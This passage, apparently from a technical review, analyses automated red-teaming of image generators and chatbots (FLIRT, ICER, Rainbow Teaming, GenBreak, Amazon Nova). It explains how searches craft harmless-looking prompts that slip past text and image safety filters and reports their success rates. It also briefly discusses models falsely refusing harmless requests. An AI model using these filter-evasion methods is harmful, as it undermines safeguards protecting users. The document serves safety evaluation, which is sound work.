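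The experiment also used Perspective both to guide the search and to measure the result, so some of the fall in toxicity may come from wording that Perspective scores too low. Scoring the finished prompts with a second text classifier would show how much.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and describe several other weaknesses:

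- The score doesn't measure how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. Jigsaw scaled it on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so 0.5 has no fixed meaning for image prompts.
- Perspective often misses hostility that readers can recognize only with background knowledge.
- In Jigsaw's own early tests, some harmless sentences scored as toxic just because they named a minority identity. If such errors persist, a low-toxicity weight could push harmless prompts about these groups out of the exemplar list, and the search would test the target less on them.
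- Only the first 501 characters of a text count. This matters little for FLIRT's short prompts but could matter for newer image generators that accept long descriptions.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to select an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) showed that testing the same language models at different times led to different conclusions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts moved about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. The original FLIRT prompts might therefore get different scores today.

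### Repeating the experiment after 2026

The original test will soon be impossible to repeat. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or higher quotas only until February 2026, so as of October 2026, only people who already have access can run the test.

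Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive can't replace the service in FLIRT, because each run writes new prompts and needs their scores to update the exemplar list. It could help testers choose a replacement, though. They could run another classifier on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. (The archive contains only record identifiers and scores, so they would first have to get the texts from the original datasets.)

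For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses its concept of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma instead take a written policy as part of their input, so a tester could describe the image requests that a particular service forbids. That would be a more realistic test than a score for rude comments, as long as the tester saves the policy and the model version with the results.

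Percentages from a new classifier will not be comparable with those from 2023. But a tester could check whether the trade-off still appears by running the search with weights of 0 and 0.5 and scoring both sets of prompts with the new classifier.

### With the image filter on

Stable Diffusion's built-in filter checks the finished image, so inoffensive wording doesn't help a prompt get past it. Mehrabi and colleagues ran all the methods with this filter on, using the first seed set and no low-toxicity weight. The table gives attack success, with the unique share in brackets, both in percent.

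| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 86.3 (43.3) | 48.7 (98.8) | 45.7 (97.4) | 25.7 (95.0) | 33.2 (98.8) |
| Weak | 79.6 (19.5) | 46.1 (99.4) | 48.2 (97.3) | 80.9 (5.8) | 29.5 (95.9) |
| Medium | 57.3 (63.5) | 40.0 (99.0) | 40.0 (97.5) | 17.3 (52.6) | 14.2 (97.9) |
| Strong | 55.0 (89.3) | 36.9 (98.9) | 37.6 (97.9) | 11.9 (90.8) | 12.2 (100.0) |
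| Max | 23.4 (90.6) | 26.2 (97.0) | 28.3 (98.6) | 77.7 (17.5) | 8.0 (98.7) |

For the scoring rule, the filtered runs can be compared directly with the runs without a low-toxicity weight, which used the same seeds with the filter off. Success fell on all five targets with the filter on, but only from 93.2% to 86.3% on plain Stable Diffusion and from 84.7% to 79.6% on the weak setting. The largest drop was on the strong setting, from 86.8% to 55.0%. Averages over all three seed sets would be a misleading baseline because they would suggest that the filter had no effect on the first two targets.

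The small drops on those two targets make sense because the filter screens only for sexual content. If the classifiers label a blacked-out image as safe, the prompt fails and can't become an exemplar, which would steer the search towards subjects the filter doesn't screen for, such as violence. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report successes by category, so this explanation is untested.

FIFO's success rate on the max setting was higher with the filter on, at 77.7%. Without the filter, it averaged 46.7% over the three seed sets, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. One of three values can't be more than √2 standard deviations above their average, so the unfiltered result for the first seed set was at most 77%. Since the filter can't make the target produce more unsafe images, the increase must come from differences between the runs. At most 175 of the 1,000 prompts were distinct, so one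 successful prompt and its copies may have dominated the filtered run.

Accounting for repetition also changes the ranking of the other rules. The same calculation as in the main experiments gives LIFO 455 to 482 different successful prompts per 1,000 on the weak setting, and the scoring rule at most 195. LIFO also led on the max setting, where it found 269 to 283 and the scoring rule found 140 to 234. The scoring rule did better on the strong setting, where it found at least 443 and LIFO found at most 376.

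A test of a product with both a text filter and an image filter would need to combine the two experiments, with the low-toxicity weight on and the image filter active. Mehrabi and colleagues report only the separate tests.

### Expanding human-written prompts without a feedback loop

Another way to find inoffensive prompts is to start with ones that people have written. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts from the Nibbler contest, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They used the participants' notes to identify seven strategies, such as vague wording, double meanings, and changes to the place or the people in a scene.

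Four language models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 90b, ChatGPT 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each wrote five variants of every seed prompt for each of seven strategies. An algorithm sorted the 20 candidates for each seed and strategy into four groups by the similarity of their embeddings and kept one from each group, so a seed produced 28 new prompts. The language models refused some requests, which left 27,650 prompts. Five image models then generated one image for each prompt.

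The images didn't influence later prompts, so the method can't get stuck repeating an early success, as FLIRT can. But it also has no way to drop a strategy that doesn't work on a particular target.

Quaye and colleagues compared the expanded set with the original prompts and with two simpler ways of using language models. The table shows the share of images each classifier flagged and two measures of geographic diversity.

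| Prompt set | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Different places | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human prompts | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 | 5.28 |
| Seeds without strategies | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 | 6.34 |
| Strategies without seeds | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 | 5.99 |
| Seeds and strategies | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 | 7.48 |

They describe the expanded prompts' average success rate as comparable with the human prompts'. The averages over the three classifiers are similar, at 26.3% and 25.0% respectively. But NudeNet and Q16 flagged fewer images from the expanded set, and only the Stable Diffusion filter flagged more.

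The comparison also favors the human prompts. Their set contains only images that contest participants had picked out as harmful, whereas the expanded set includes every image generated. It would be fairer to generate new images from the 1,000 original prompts and count them all.

The results by category raise doubts about the classifiers. The Stable Diffusion filter is meant to detect sexual content, but it flagged 40.7% of images from the bias category and 39.6% from the sexual one. NudeNet, a nudity classifier, flagged 31.2% of images from the hate category. Either many of the expanded prompts produced nudity regardless of category, or the classifiers raised many false alarms. Someone would have to check a sample of the images to tell which.

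Even people find bias difficult to judge. In the first round of the Nibbler contest, participants labeled 407 images as stereotyped or biased, but at least three of the five raters agreed in only three cases.

The diversity figures cover only the places and the national, religious or political groups that prompts mention. Entropy measures how evenly these mentions are spread. If *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that go to place or group *i*, it is

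*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

An entropy of *H* corresponds to 2^*H* equally common places or groups, so the human prompts were as varied as about 39 of these and the expanded set as about 179. Variety did increase, but the expanded set also contained almost 28 times as many prompts, and one of the seven strategies asked for different locations. These figures aren't comparable with FLIRT's unique share, because two nearly identical prompts about different countries would still raise the place count.

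The evaluation covers the images and the variety of the prompts but doesn't check whether the new prompts are still inoffensive. A language model might turn an innocent-looking seed into a variant that a text filter would block. The Nibbler raters could have judged a sample of the new prompts, or the researchers could have run a text classifier on all of them.

The human-written prompts could also serve as seeds for FLIRT. FLIRT's original seeds describe unsafe scenes openly, so a search with a low-toxicity weight first has to move away from them. Repeating the experiment on plain Stable Diffusion with four Nibbler prompts as seeds would show how much of the 39.6-point drop in attack success came from the original seeds.

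## Larger memories of past successes, 2024 to 2026

All four FLIRT update rules limit the search's memory to four prompts, however many have succeeded. If the search drops a prompt and none of the remaining exemplars use the same approach, the red LM can only rediscover that approach by chance.

A longer list is the simplest remedy, but each added example lengthens the input, and the language model in Meyerson and colleagues' experiment copied its examples more often with five than with four. A search can instead store past prompts outside the input and pick a few for each attempt. SFS does this with a fixed pool, and Korbak and colleagues' search does it with a growing one. Both choose each prompt by the score of its own output. *In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) presents ICER, a search that chooses stored prompts by how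 well they have worked as examples.

### ICER's growing database

ICER first appeared in November 2024, and the figures below come from its 2026 version. Each attempt starts from a given request for content that the target shouldn't depict. The red LM rewrites the request to make the target generate an unsafe image anyway, and the new prompt has to keep the request's meaning. Three exemplars guide each rewrite. They come from a database of earlier attempts that grows during the search.

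ICER's database stores near-successes as well as successes, which gives the search more prompts to build on. This matters most against a well-defended target, where a FLIRT list rarely changes because few attempts succeed. Some near-successes will never lead to a success, though, so the search needs a way to identify which stored prompts are worth showing again.

### Thompson sampling

Choosing exemplars from such a database is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds must divide the available plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. In ICER, each stored prompt is a machine, showing it to the red LM is a play, and a successful new prompt is a win.

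Thompson sampling represents the uncertainty about each exemplar's success rate *θ* with a Beta distribution. This is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

density of *θ* ∝ *θ*^(*a* − 1) · (1 − *θ*)^(*b* − 1)

The mean of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a* / (*a* + *b*). With *a* = *b* = 1, every success rate is equally likely. As the two parameters grow, the distribution narrows around the mean. Beta(4, 2) and Beta(40, 20) both have a mean of 0.67, but their standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.06.

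After an attempt, the search updates the exemplars that the red LM saw:

- If the new prompt succeeded, *a* rises by 1.
- If it failed, *b* rises by 1.

To choose the next exemplars, the search draws one random number from each exemplar's distribution and picks those with the highest numbers. The chance that an exemplar's number is the highest therefore equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best exemplar.

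Suppose the database contains two exemplars and the red LM receives one. Exemplar A has led to three successes and one failure. If every exemplar starts at Beta(1, 1), A is now at Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67. Exemplar B is new and still at Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. A rule that always took the higher mean would choose A and leave B untested. Under Thompson sampling, B has a one in three chance of getting the higher draw. If the draws are 0.61 for A and 0.74 for B, the red LM receives B.

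| Result of showing B | B's distribution | B's mean | Chance that B beats A in the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 52% |
| Failure | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 14% |

One success raises B to the same mean as A. B then has a slight advantage in the next draw, because its wider distribution produces more high numbers. One failure makes B unlikely to come up soon, but it remains in the database in case A stops working.

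These updates depend on which scores count as a success. *In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives two thresholds, 0.8 in its algorithm and 0.6 in its update equation. In the example, an attempt that scores 0.7 would move B's mean to 0.33 with the 0.8 threshold and to 0.67 with the 0.6 threshold. Anyone rebuilding the search has to choose between them.

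Thompson sampling largely solves the scoring rule's problem with lucky images. A weak prompt that scored high by chance may still enter ICER's database, but each failed attempt that used it as an example makes the search less likely to choose it again. The record of these attempts also measures how well a prompt works as an example, which is more useful than its own score. A prompt can work well itself and still be a poor example, for instance because it depends on one unusual word that the red LM can't transfer to other requests.

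Showing three exemplars at once makes the record less precise, since one result can't reveal which of the three helped. A weak exemplar that happens to appear beside two strong ones gets the same credit. Over many attempts with different combinations these errors should average out, but an exemplar that the search has shown only a few times may have a misleading record. (AdvPIE, the search in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), uses a ranked memory instead.)

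### ICER against FLIRT's scoring rule

The ICER experiments re-tested FLIRT's scoring rule on six image models with safety defences. Both searches used the same red LM, Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Two of the targets were ESD, a version of Stable Diffusion whose weights were retrained to remove a concept, and AdvUnlearn, which strengthens this kind of retraining with adversarial prompts. The table gives the success rates for nudity, first for the standard run and then for a run that continued until 300 iterations had brought nothing new.

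| Target | Run | ICER | FLIRT, scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Standard | 48.71% | 34.55% |
| ESD | Until nothing new | 60.94% | 47.85% |
| AdvUnlearn | Standard | 17.60% | 6.22% |
| AdvUnlearn | Until nothing new | 27.25% | 14.81% |

The longer runs test whether FLIRT was just slower than ICER. FLIRT's success rate rose by 13.3 percentage points on ESD and 8.6 on AdvUnlearn, but ICER's rose by about as much. ICER's lead shrank from 14.2 to 13.1 points on ESD and grew from 11.4 to 12.4 on AdvUnlearn. With the extra iterations, FLIRT almost matched ICER's standard-length result on ESD but fell further short on AdvUnlearn. Some requests therefore seem to be out of reach for FLIRT's four-prompt list even in longer runs.

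These percentages aren't comparable with those from the original FLIRT experiments, where repeating a good prompt raised attack success. The ICER figures keep rising as the run goes on, so they appear to count the requests for which the search found a working version, and finding the same success again wouldn't raise that count.

### How much comes from memory and how much from selection

ICER accumulates new exemplars and chooses among them with Thompson sampling, instead of relying on a fixed set. A further experiment on ESD varied the source of the exemplars. Fixed handcrafted exemplars reached 15.24%, random draws from the growing database reached 43.35%, and Thompson sampling reached 48.71%.

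ICER's 48.71% comes from the full run, but the result for the handcrafted exemplars, 33.5 points lower, matches a figure for a single pass over the requests. The difference in run length may therefore explain part of the 28.1 points that seem to come from the growing database. The other 5.4 points seem to come from Thompson sampling. In a single pass, ICER reached 24.25%, which is 9.0 points above the handcrafted exemplars under equal conditions. A single pass gives the database little time to fill, so this comparison probably understates the value of memory in a long run. A full run with the handcrafted exemplars would settle how much the database adds.

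The other two results both appear to come from full runs, and the difference between them is small. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of a 5.4-point gain is due to chance.

Random draws from the database also did 8.8 points better than FLIRT's scoring rule. The scoring rule keeps only four prompts, chosen by score, while random draws give every stored prompt an equal chance, including the near-successes. Keeping more of what the search finds may matter more than ranking it well. This fits the SFS results in the chatbot experiments, where a large pool preserved variety even at a very low temperature.

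### Counting strategies instead of wordings

The earlier comparisons of the update rules relied on unique share. The ICER experiments also sorted prompts by strategy, the general way a prompt gets around the defence. The effective number of strategies, *N*, is the same measure as 2^*H* for the places and groups in the expanded Nibbler prompts, except that *pᵢ* is now the share of prompts that use strategy *i*. If five strategies are equally common, *N* is 5. If one of three strategies accounts for 80% of the prompts and the other two for 10% each, *N* is only 1.9.

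The effective number of strategies, calculated from the published counts, is 5.41 for ICER and 2.38 for FLIRT. This means FLIRT's prompts were about as varied as if it had used two or three strategies equally often.

Unique share can't show this difference. A thousand prompts that apply one trick to a thousand slightly different sentences have a unique share of 100% but an effective number of 1. They may all expose the same weakness, which a developer could fix with one repair, while five strategies are more likely to need separate repairs.

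The effective number of strategies, *N*, depends on how finely someone divides them, so splitting a common strategy into two raises *N* without any change to the prompts. *N* also ignores repetition within a strategy. Five prompts that each use a different strategy would give an *N* of 5 even if each were repeated 200 times. *N* is therefore most informative alongside a count of distinct successes, and comparable only between searches whose prompts were sorted the same way.

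### How the new task affects FLIRT

Mehrabi and colleagues designed FLIRT to write new prompts freely, and counted any unsafe image as a success. For the ICER comparison, FLIRT had to be adapted to a task in which every prompt belongs to a particular request.

This change removes one of FLIRT's advantages. In free generation, the red LM can drop subjects that the target handles well and concentrate on one that works. When each request has to keep its meaning, a list full of prompts about one scene may pull the rewrite of a different request towards that scene, and the result no longer counts. The scoring rule would make this worse by keeping the four highest scorers, whichever requests they came from. ICER's larger database is more likely to contain a suitable example for the next request, although Thompson sampling chooses examples by past success, not similarity to that request.

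The comparison is still relevant to a developer who has a list of forbidden content and wants to know how much of it the target can be made to produce. It is less informative about open-ended exploration, where nobody has specified the failures in advance. ICER depends on the requests it receives, so it is unlikely to find a kind of unsafe image that none of them concerns.

The version of FLIRT tested also matters. Scoring-LIFO repeated itself far less than the scoring rule in the original experiments, so it might have come closer to ICER's number of strategies. The scoring rule with a diversity weight might have too. A small discrepancy also suggests that the re-test didn't follow the original in every detail. In the ICER description, Zephyr-7B replaces GPT-2 as the red LM, but Mehrabi and colleagues used GPT-Neo. Zephyr-7B is larger and newer than either, so the replacement probably helped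 FLIRT.

A more direct test of memory would limit ICER's database to four prompts and change nothing else. If the success rate then fell to about FLIRT's level, memory size would probably explain the difference between the two. If it stayed high, the difference would have to come from something else, such as how each search presents its exemplars.

### Rainbow Teaming's archive

Even a large database can fill up with versions of one prompt. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which targeted language models, prevents this by storing one prompt in each of 100 cells, arranged in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. At each iteration, the search picks a random stored prompt and a different cell, preferring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and style. A second language model compares the target's replies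 to the new prompt and the cell's current one, and the prompt that drew the more harmful reply stays in the cell. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

In the archive, a new prompt can replace only the one in its own cell, so one strong prompt can't take over as it can under FLIRT's scoring rule. The search also favours weak cells, which directs it towards areas where it has had little success, whereas FLIRT's exemplars keep leading it back to what already works.

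The success rates count only the 100 prompts in the final archive and exclude earlier failed attempts. The same count would be meaningless for FLIRT, because every prompt in its list except the seeds has succeeded by definition.

Categories alone did not prevent repetition. The cells overlap, so nearly the same text can fit several of them. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded new prompts whose wording was too close to the prompt they came from, which removed about 24% of them. They also ran the search against Llama 2-chat 7B without this filter:

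| | Attack success | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With similarity filter | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without similarity filter | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio shows how much a standard program can shrink the archive's text, and repetitive text shrinks more. Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells. Success rose by 7 percentage points, and the archive became far more repetitive. FLIRT has the same trade-off, but it is much more favorable here because the filter reduced success only slightly, and 92 of 100 prompts in the filtered archive still worked.

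Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether building on stored prompts helps. When searching for trivia questions that the target answers wrongly, they compared the normal search with one that wrote each question from scratch. The normal search filled 97% of the archive, compared with 90% for the from-scratch version, and its questions were more effective and more varied. For harmful replies, starting from scratch was also less effective than the normal search, as was a version that only rewrote prompts within their own cells. A prompt that works in one category can apparently help the search find one in another, and FLIRT has few such starting points because it keeps only four exemplars.

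They chose pairwise comparison over numerical scores partly because a score with a fixed maximum stops being useful once a prompt reaches that maximum. FLIRT's scoring rule has the same problem once all its exemplars score close to the maximum of 2.

The varied prompts proved useful as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found and tested it on 300 others. The success rate of those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, the success rate still reached 39%. Testing on a stored set of prompts, even a varied one, can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against a new search.

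The main limitation is that someone has to define the grid beforehand. The search covers the chosen categories thoroughly but has no place for failures outside them. It also throws away good prompts, because two quite different ones can't share a cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this one-prompt limit by storing every prompt that passes a quality threshold and differs enough in wording. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by attack strategy and encoding, so that defenders can sort the results more easily. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are. It starts from the observation that selecting prompts by a single harmfulness score can keep favoring one family of attacks, as the FLIRT results also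 suggest.

All four methods were made for language models, and Samvelyan and colleagues mention vision models only as future work. For an image generator, the grid could have the seven content categories behind FLIRT's seed prompts on one axis and the level of detail on the other. A single lucky image could put a weak prompt in a cell, so prompts should be compared using several images each.

### GenBreak's diversity rewards

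Another way to keep past successes is to train the red LM on them. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. The model was first fine-tuned on rewritten prompts and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it writes a group of prompts for each starting prompt and learns from those that get higher rewards than the rest. The reward combines the image's unsafety score, success in passing text and image filters, the absence of explicit words, and three kinds of diversity. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with filters, between 60.8% and 89.7% of the resulting prompts passed the filters and produced an unsafe image, depending on the category. The baselines never exceeded 18.7%.

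Part of the fine-tuning data came from a feedback loop. For each of 500 starting prompts per category, an uncensored language model made 20 attempts and saw its earlier attempts with their scores, much as in OPRO. Wang and colleagues kept the best 20% of the 10,000 attempts in each category, about 2,000, and used them to fine-tune the red LM. FLIRT would have dropped nearly all of these from its list.

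The diversity rewards compare each new prompt with a pool of recent ones. This pool has the opposite purpose from an exemplar list, because the red LM loses reward for resembling the prompts in it. The first reward penalises shared wording, measured by Self-BLEU, and the second penalises similar meaning. The third compares the images, so it can detect differently worded prompts that produce nearly the same picture.

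Wang and colleagues deliberately limited the pool to recent prompts. An earlier method, curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), compares each prompt with everything the red LM has written so far. It therefore keeps penalising an approach that worked early on, and the red LM may stop using that approach altogether. With a limited pool, the penalty fades and the red LM can use the approach again. Forgetting can therefore be useful when the listed examples are ones to avoid, though it is harmful when they are ones to imitate.

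The table compares GenBreak with CRT and with plain reinforcement learning, which rewards only unsafe images. Higher diversity values mean more variety.

| Category | Method | Unsafe images past the filters | Average image score | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning | Diversity of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Plain | 0.7% | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Nudity | CRT | 2.9% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
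| Nudity | GenBreak | 60.8% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Violence | Plain | 0.0% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Violence | CRT | 0.2% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Violence | GenBreak | 89.7% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Hate | Plain | 18.7% | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Hate | CRT | 2.9% | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Hate | GenBreak | 84.6% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Plain reinforcement learning collapsed onto a few prompts in all three categories, as Perez and colleagues' most aggressive runs had in 2022. CRT avoided the collapse and still produced highly unsafe images, but nearly all its prompts contained explicit words, so the filters blocked them. Rewarding diversity evidently doesn't make prompts less offensive. Making them less offensive took a separate reward, just as FLIRT needed its low-toxicity weight.

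GenBreak was less diverse than CRT in six of the nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the other requirements, which leave fewer prompts to choose from, and consider the loss worthwhile. The image diversity score can also be misleading. Plain reinforcement learning on hate scored 0.66, the highest in the table, although its prompts were almost identical and its images mostly harmless. Varied harmless images are easy to produce, so the measure would be more informative if it included only unsafe ones.

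Wang and colleagues removed individual rewards in the nudity category and found that the two rewards for varied prompts also kept the red LM from settling too early on a mediocre approach. This helped it reach the harder goal of passing the filters without explicit words. Diversity can therefore raise success over a long search, even though a higher diversity weight lowered success in FLIRT's 1,000 iterations. The image reward slightly worsened some of the other results, and Wang and colleagues treat it as optional.

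GenBreak requires more preparation than FLIRT or ICER, which leave the red LM's weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained a separate red LM for each target and each category of content. Training also requires a score for every image, including those the filter blocks. A developer testing its own model can score the blocked images, but an outside tester usually doesn't receive them.

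## Industrial use and checks by other judges, 2025 and 2026

Amazon used an adapted version of FLIRT to test Nova, a family of commercial models that it announced in December 2024. The first models were Micro, Lite and Pro, which generate text; Canvas, which generates images; and Reel, which generates short videos. Amazon (2025) outlines the adapted search in its Nova technical report.

The search starts with prompts that human evaluators identified as potential violations of Amazon's goals for responsible AI, in areas such as safety, fairness and privacy. Each area has its own red LM, which writes new prompts based on instructions and some of these seed prompts. Amazon then evaluates the tested model's responses and keeps the prompts that drew prohibited ones for the next round.

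The original FLIRT experiments mixed several kinds of unsafe content in one list of four exemplars, so an easy subject could take over the search. Giving each area its own seeds makes this less likely, but the red LM can still repeat itself within an area. In a blog post from the launch, Amazon adds that successful prompts become the seeds for the next round. It doesn't specify whether they replace the earlier seeds, in which case the human-written ones may be gone after one round, or join them, which would make the search more like Korbak and colleagues' growing pool.

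Amazon also extended the search to several languages, to inputs and outputs other than text, and to multi-turn exchanges, in which an attack spans several messages. Unique share is an even weaker measure of diversity for these exchanges, because two conversations can follow the same plan in different words.

The automated search supplements human testing. Amazon's analysts and experts developed more than 300 attack techniques, and the outside firm ActiveFence wrote over 9,700 prompts in 20 categories. When testing reveals a weakness, Amazon collects similar examples for later training and adds new cases to its internal benchmarks. Samvelyan and colleagues showed with their fine-tuned model that old prompts alone are a poor test after such training, so the search has to run again each time. Amazon lists easy repetition as one advantage of automating the search.

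### Searching for false refusals

Amazon uses the same mechanism to look for false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request, such as one for an ordinary anatomical drawing. Training a model on its failures can make this problem worse, because the model may learn to avoid a whole subject.

In such a search, a prompt succeeds if it is harmless and the model refuses it, so the judge has to check both. A judge that only detected refusals would reward increasingly harmful prompts, which the model should refuse. Amazon doesn't describe the judge it used for this.

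A feedback loop can find examples of false refusals but can't show how common they are, because it searches for prompts that cause them. To measure the rate, Amazon built separate, larger test sets that imitate actual use.

### Which results Amazon publishes

The Nova report gives no attack success rate or unique share for the automated search. It also omits the update rule, the number of rounds, the name of the red LM and how Amazon judged the responses. The report mentions several output modalities, which suggests that the search covered images, but Amazon doesn't list results for Canvas or any other model. The report therefore shows that a large developer found the method useful, but it gives no evidence of how attack success trades off against diversity.

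Amazon's report on the next generation, Nova 2, gives even less detail. It mentions an upgrade to the "existing evaluation framework" and cites the 2023 FLIRT paper, but the text doesn't name FLIRT or describe the loop. The upgraded framework runs multilingual, multimodal and agentic tests. Agentic tests cover models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Amazon also adapted the framework for Nova 2 Sonic, a speech model, and Nova 2 Omni, which generates images as well as text. The citation suggests that FLIRT is still the basis, but the report doesn't show how much of the original method remains.

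Amazon reports that Nova 2 consistently rejects unsafe prompts and stays below its critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon again publishes no success rates for the automated search.

It does publish F1 scores for ten language models, including its own, as moderators of harmful text. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. Out of a maximum of 100, the models scored from 75 to 86 on two recent test sets, Aegis and WildGuard, and from 42 to 59 on an older set of toxic comments from Jigsaw. These tests don't cover images, but they show that even recent models make many mistakes as judges. A search that relies on such a judge will count some harmless outputs as successes.

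### Random errors in the feedback

Mehrabi and colleagues tested how classifier errors affect FLIRT by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the verdicts from safe to unsafe or the reverse. They used plain Stable Diffusion with the first seed set. The table gives attack success, with the unique share in brackets, both in percent.

| Verdicts flipped | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
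| 5% | 89.0 (45.4) | 77.3 (95.0) | 75.6 (95.0) | 39.0 (73.6) | 36.7 (97.5) |
| 10% | 87.9 (34.0) | 73.4 (96.9) | 73.7 (96.9) | 72.6 (55.1) | 36.9 (97.8) |
| 20% | 77.6 (42.1) | 70.5 (98.5) | 66.1 (98.5) | 39.6 (88.1) | 40.5 (98.0) |

The scoring rule had the highest success rate at every noise level, but its prompts were still much less varied than those from LIFO, Scoring-LIFO and SFS. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that their findings hold even when the classifiers make errors.

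With the same seeds and no added noise, the scoring rule's success rate was 93.2%. The fall to 77.6% looks like damage to the search, but it may come mostly from the way the results were counted. If the published rates include the flipped verdicts, a search with an original success rate *p* and a share *ε* of flipped verdicts gets a published rate *r* of

*r* = *p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε*

For *p* = 93.2% and *ε* = 20%, this gives 75.9%, close to the published 77.6%. It would also explain why SFS seemed to improve as the noise increased, because random flips push every rate towards 50%.

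Solving the formula for *p* removes this effect. Across the three noise levels, the resulting rate stays between 93% and 97% for the scoring rule, 79% and 84% for Scoring-LIFO, 77% and 80% for LIFO, and 34% and 35% for SFS. Only FIFO's rate still changes a lot, from 38% to 78% and then to 33%, and it varied widely between runs even without noise. These rates suggest that the flips hardly affected the searches other than FIFO.

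Plain Stable Diffusion is also the easiest target for this test. When 93.2% of images are unsafe and 20% of verdicts are flipped, about 98% of the prompts counted as successful did produce an image the classifiers had flagged. If only 15% of images were unsafe, the same noise would lower that share to 41%, and most new exemplars would be failures. FIFO and LIFO would add these failures to the list, but the scoring rule might keep many of them out if the flips left the probability scores unchanged. Mehrabi and colleagues report no noise test on a safer target.

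### Errors that a search can exploit

Random flips affect all prompts equally. At a noise level of 20%, any harmless prompt has a one in five chance of counting as a success, so the search can't raise that chance by writing a different one.

Real classifiers make consistent errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags every picture of a foggy graveyard but is right about everything else. If 1% of the red LM's first prompts produce such pictures, the classifier is 99% accurate on that first set. But it counts every graveyard prompt as a success. Once one of these prompts is in the exemplar list, the red LM writes more prompts like it, and false successes can grow from 1% of the prompts to most of them.

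The scoring rule is especially vulnerable to classifier errors because it favors the images with the highest unsafety scores, including harmless ones that a classifier confidently mislabels. Such errors have less influence under LIFO, since a false success can occupy only one of its four places.

The FLIRT experiments used Q16 and NudeNet both to guide the search and to score the results. A consistent classifier error would have both misdirected the search and raised its published success rate. Lee and colleagues had people check some of their chatbot results, but Mehrabi and colleagues report no such check for their images.

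They note that people could replace the classifiers, but preferred automation because viewing this material is itself harmful. A compromise is to automate the search and have people check a random sample of the successes it reports. With 100 images, the estimated share of real successes has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. The sample should come from distinct prompts, or copies of one prompt could dominate it.

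### A re-test with three other judges

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, from September 2026, compares FLIRT with AdvPIE, a newer search for prompts that look harmless but produce unsafe images. The experiments used FLIRT's scoring rule and its original seed prompts, with two changes. The score now included a penalty for harmful text, and the red LM was LLaVA-v1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters that can process images as well as text. (Leading commercial models were unsuitable as red LMs because their safeguards make them refuse this work.)

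The test covered 11 categories: the seven behind FLIRT's seed prompts, plus deception, politics, public health and spam. Each category had 30 harmless starting prompts, which each search developed over 20 rounds with three images per round. It isn't clear how the test combined these prompts with FLIRT's own seeds. For the open models, a prompt succeeded if it passed OpenAI's text moderation filter and a judge rated at least one of its three images unsafe.

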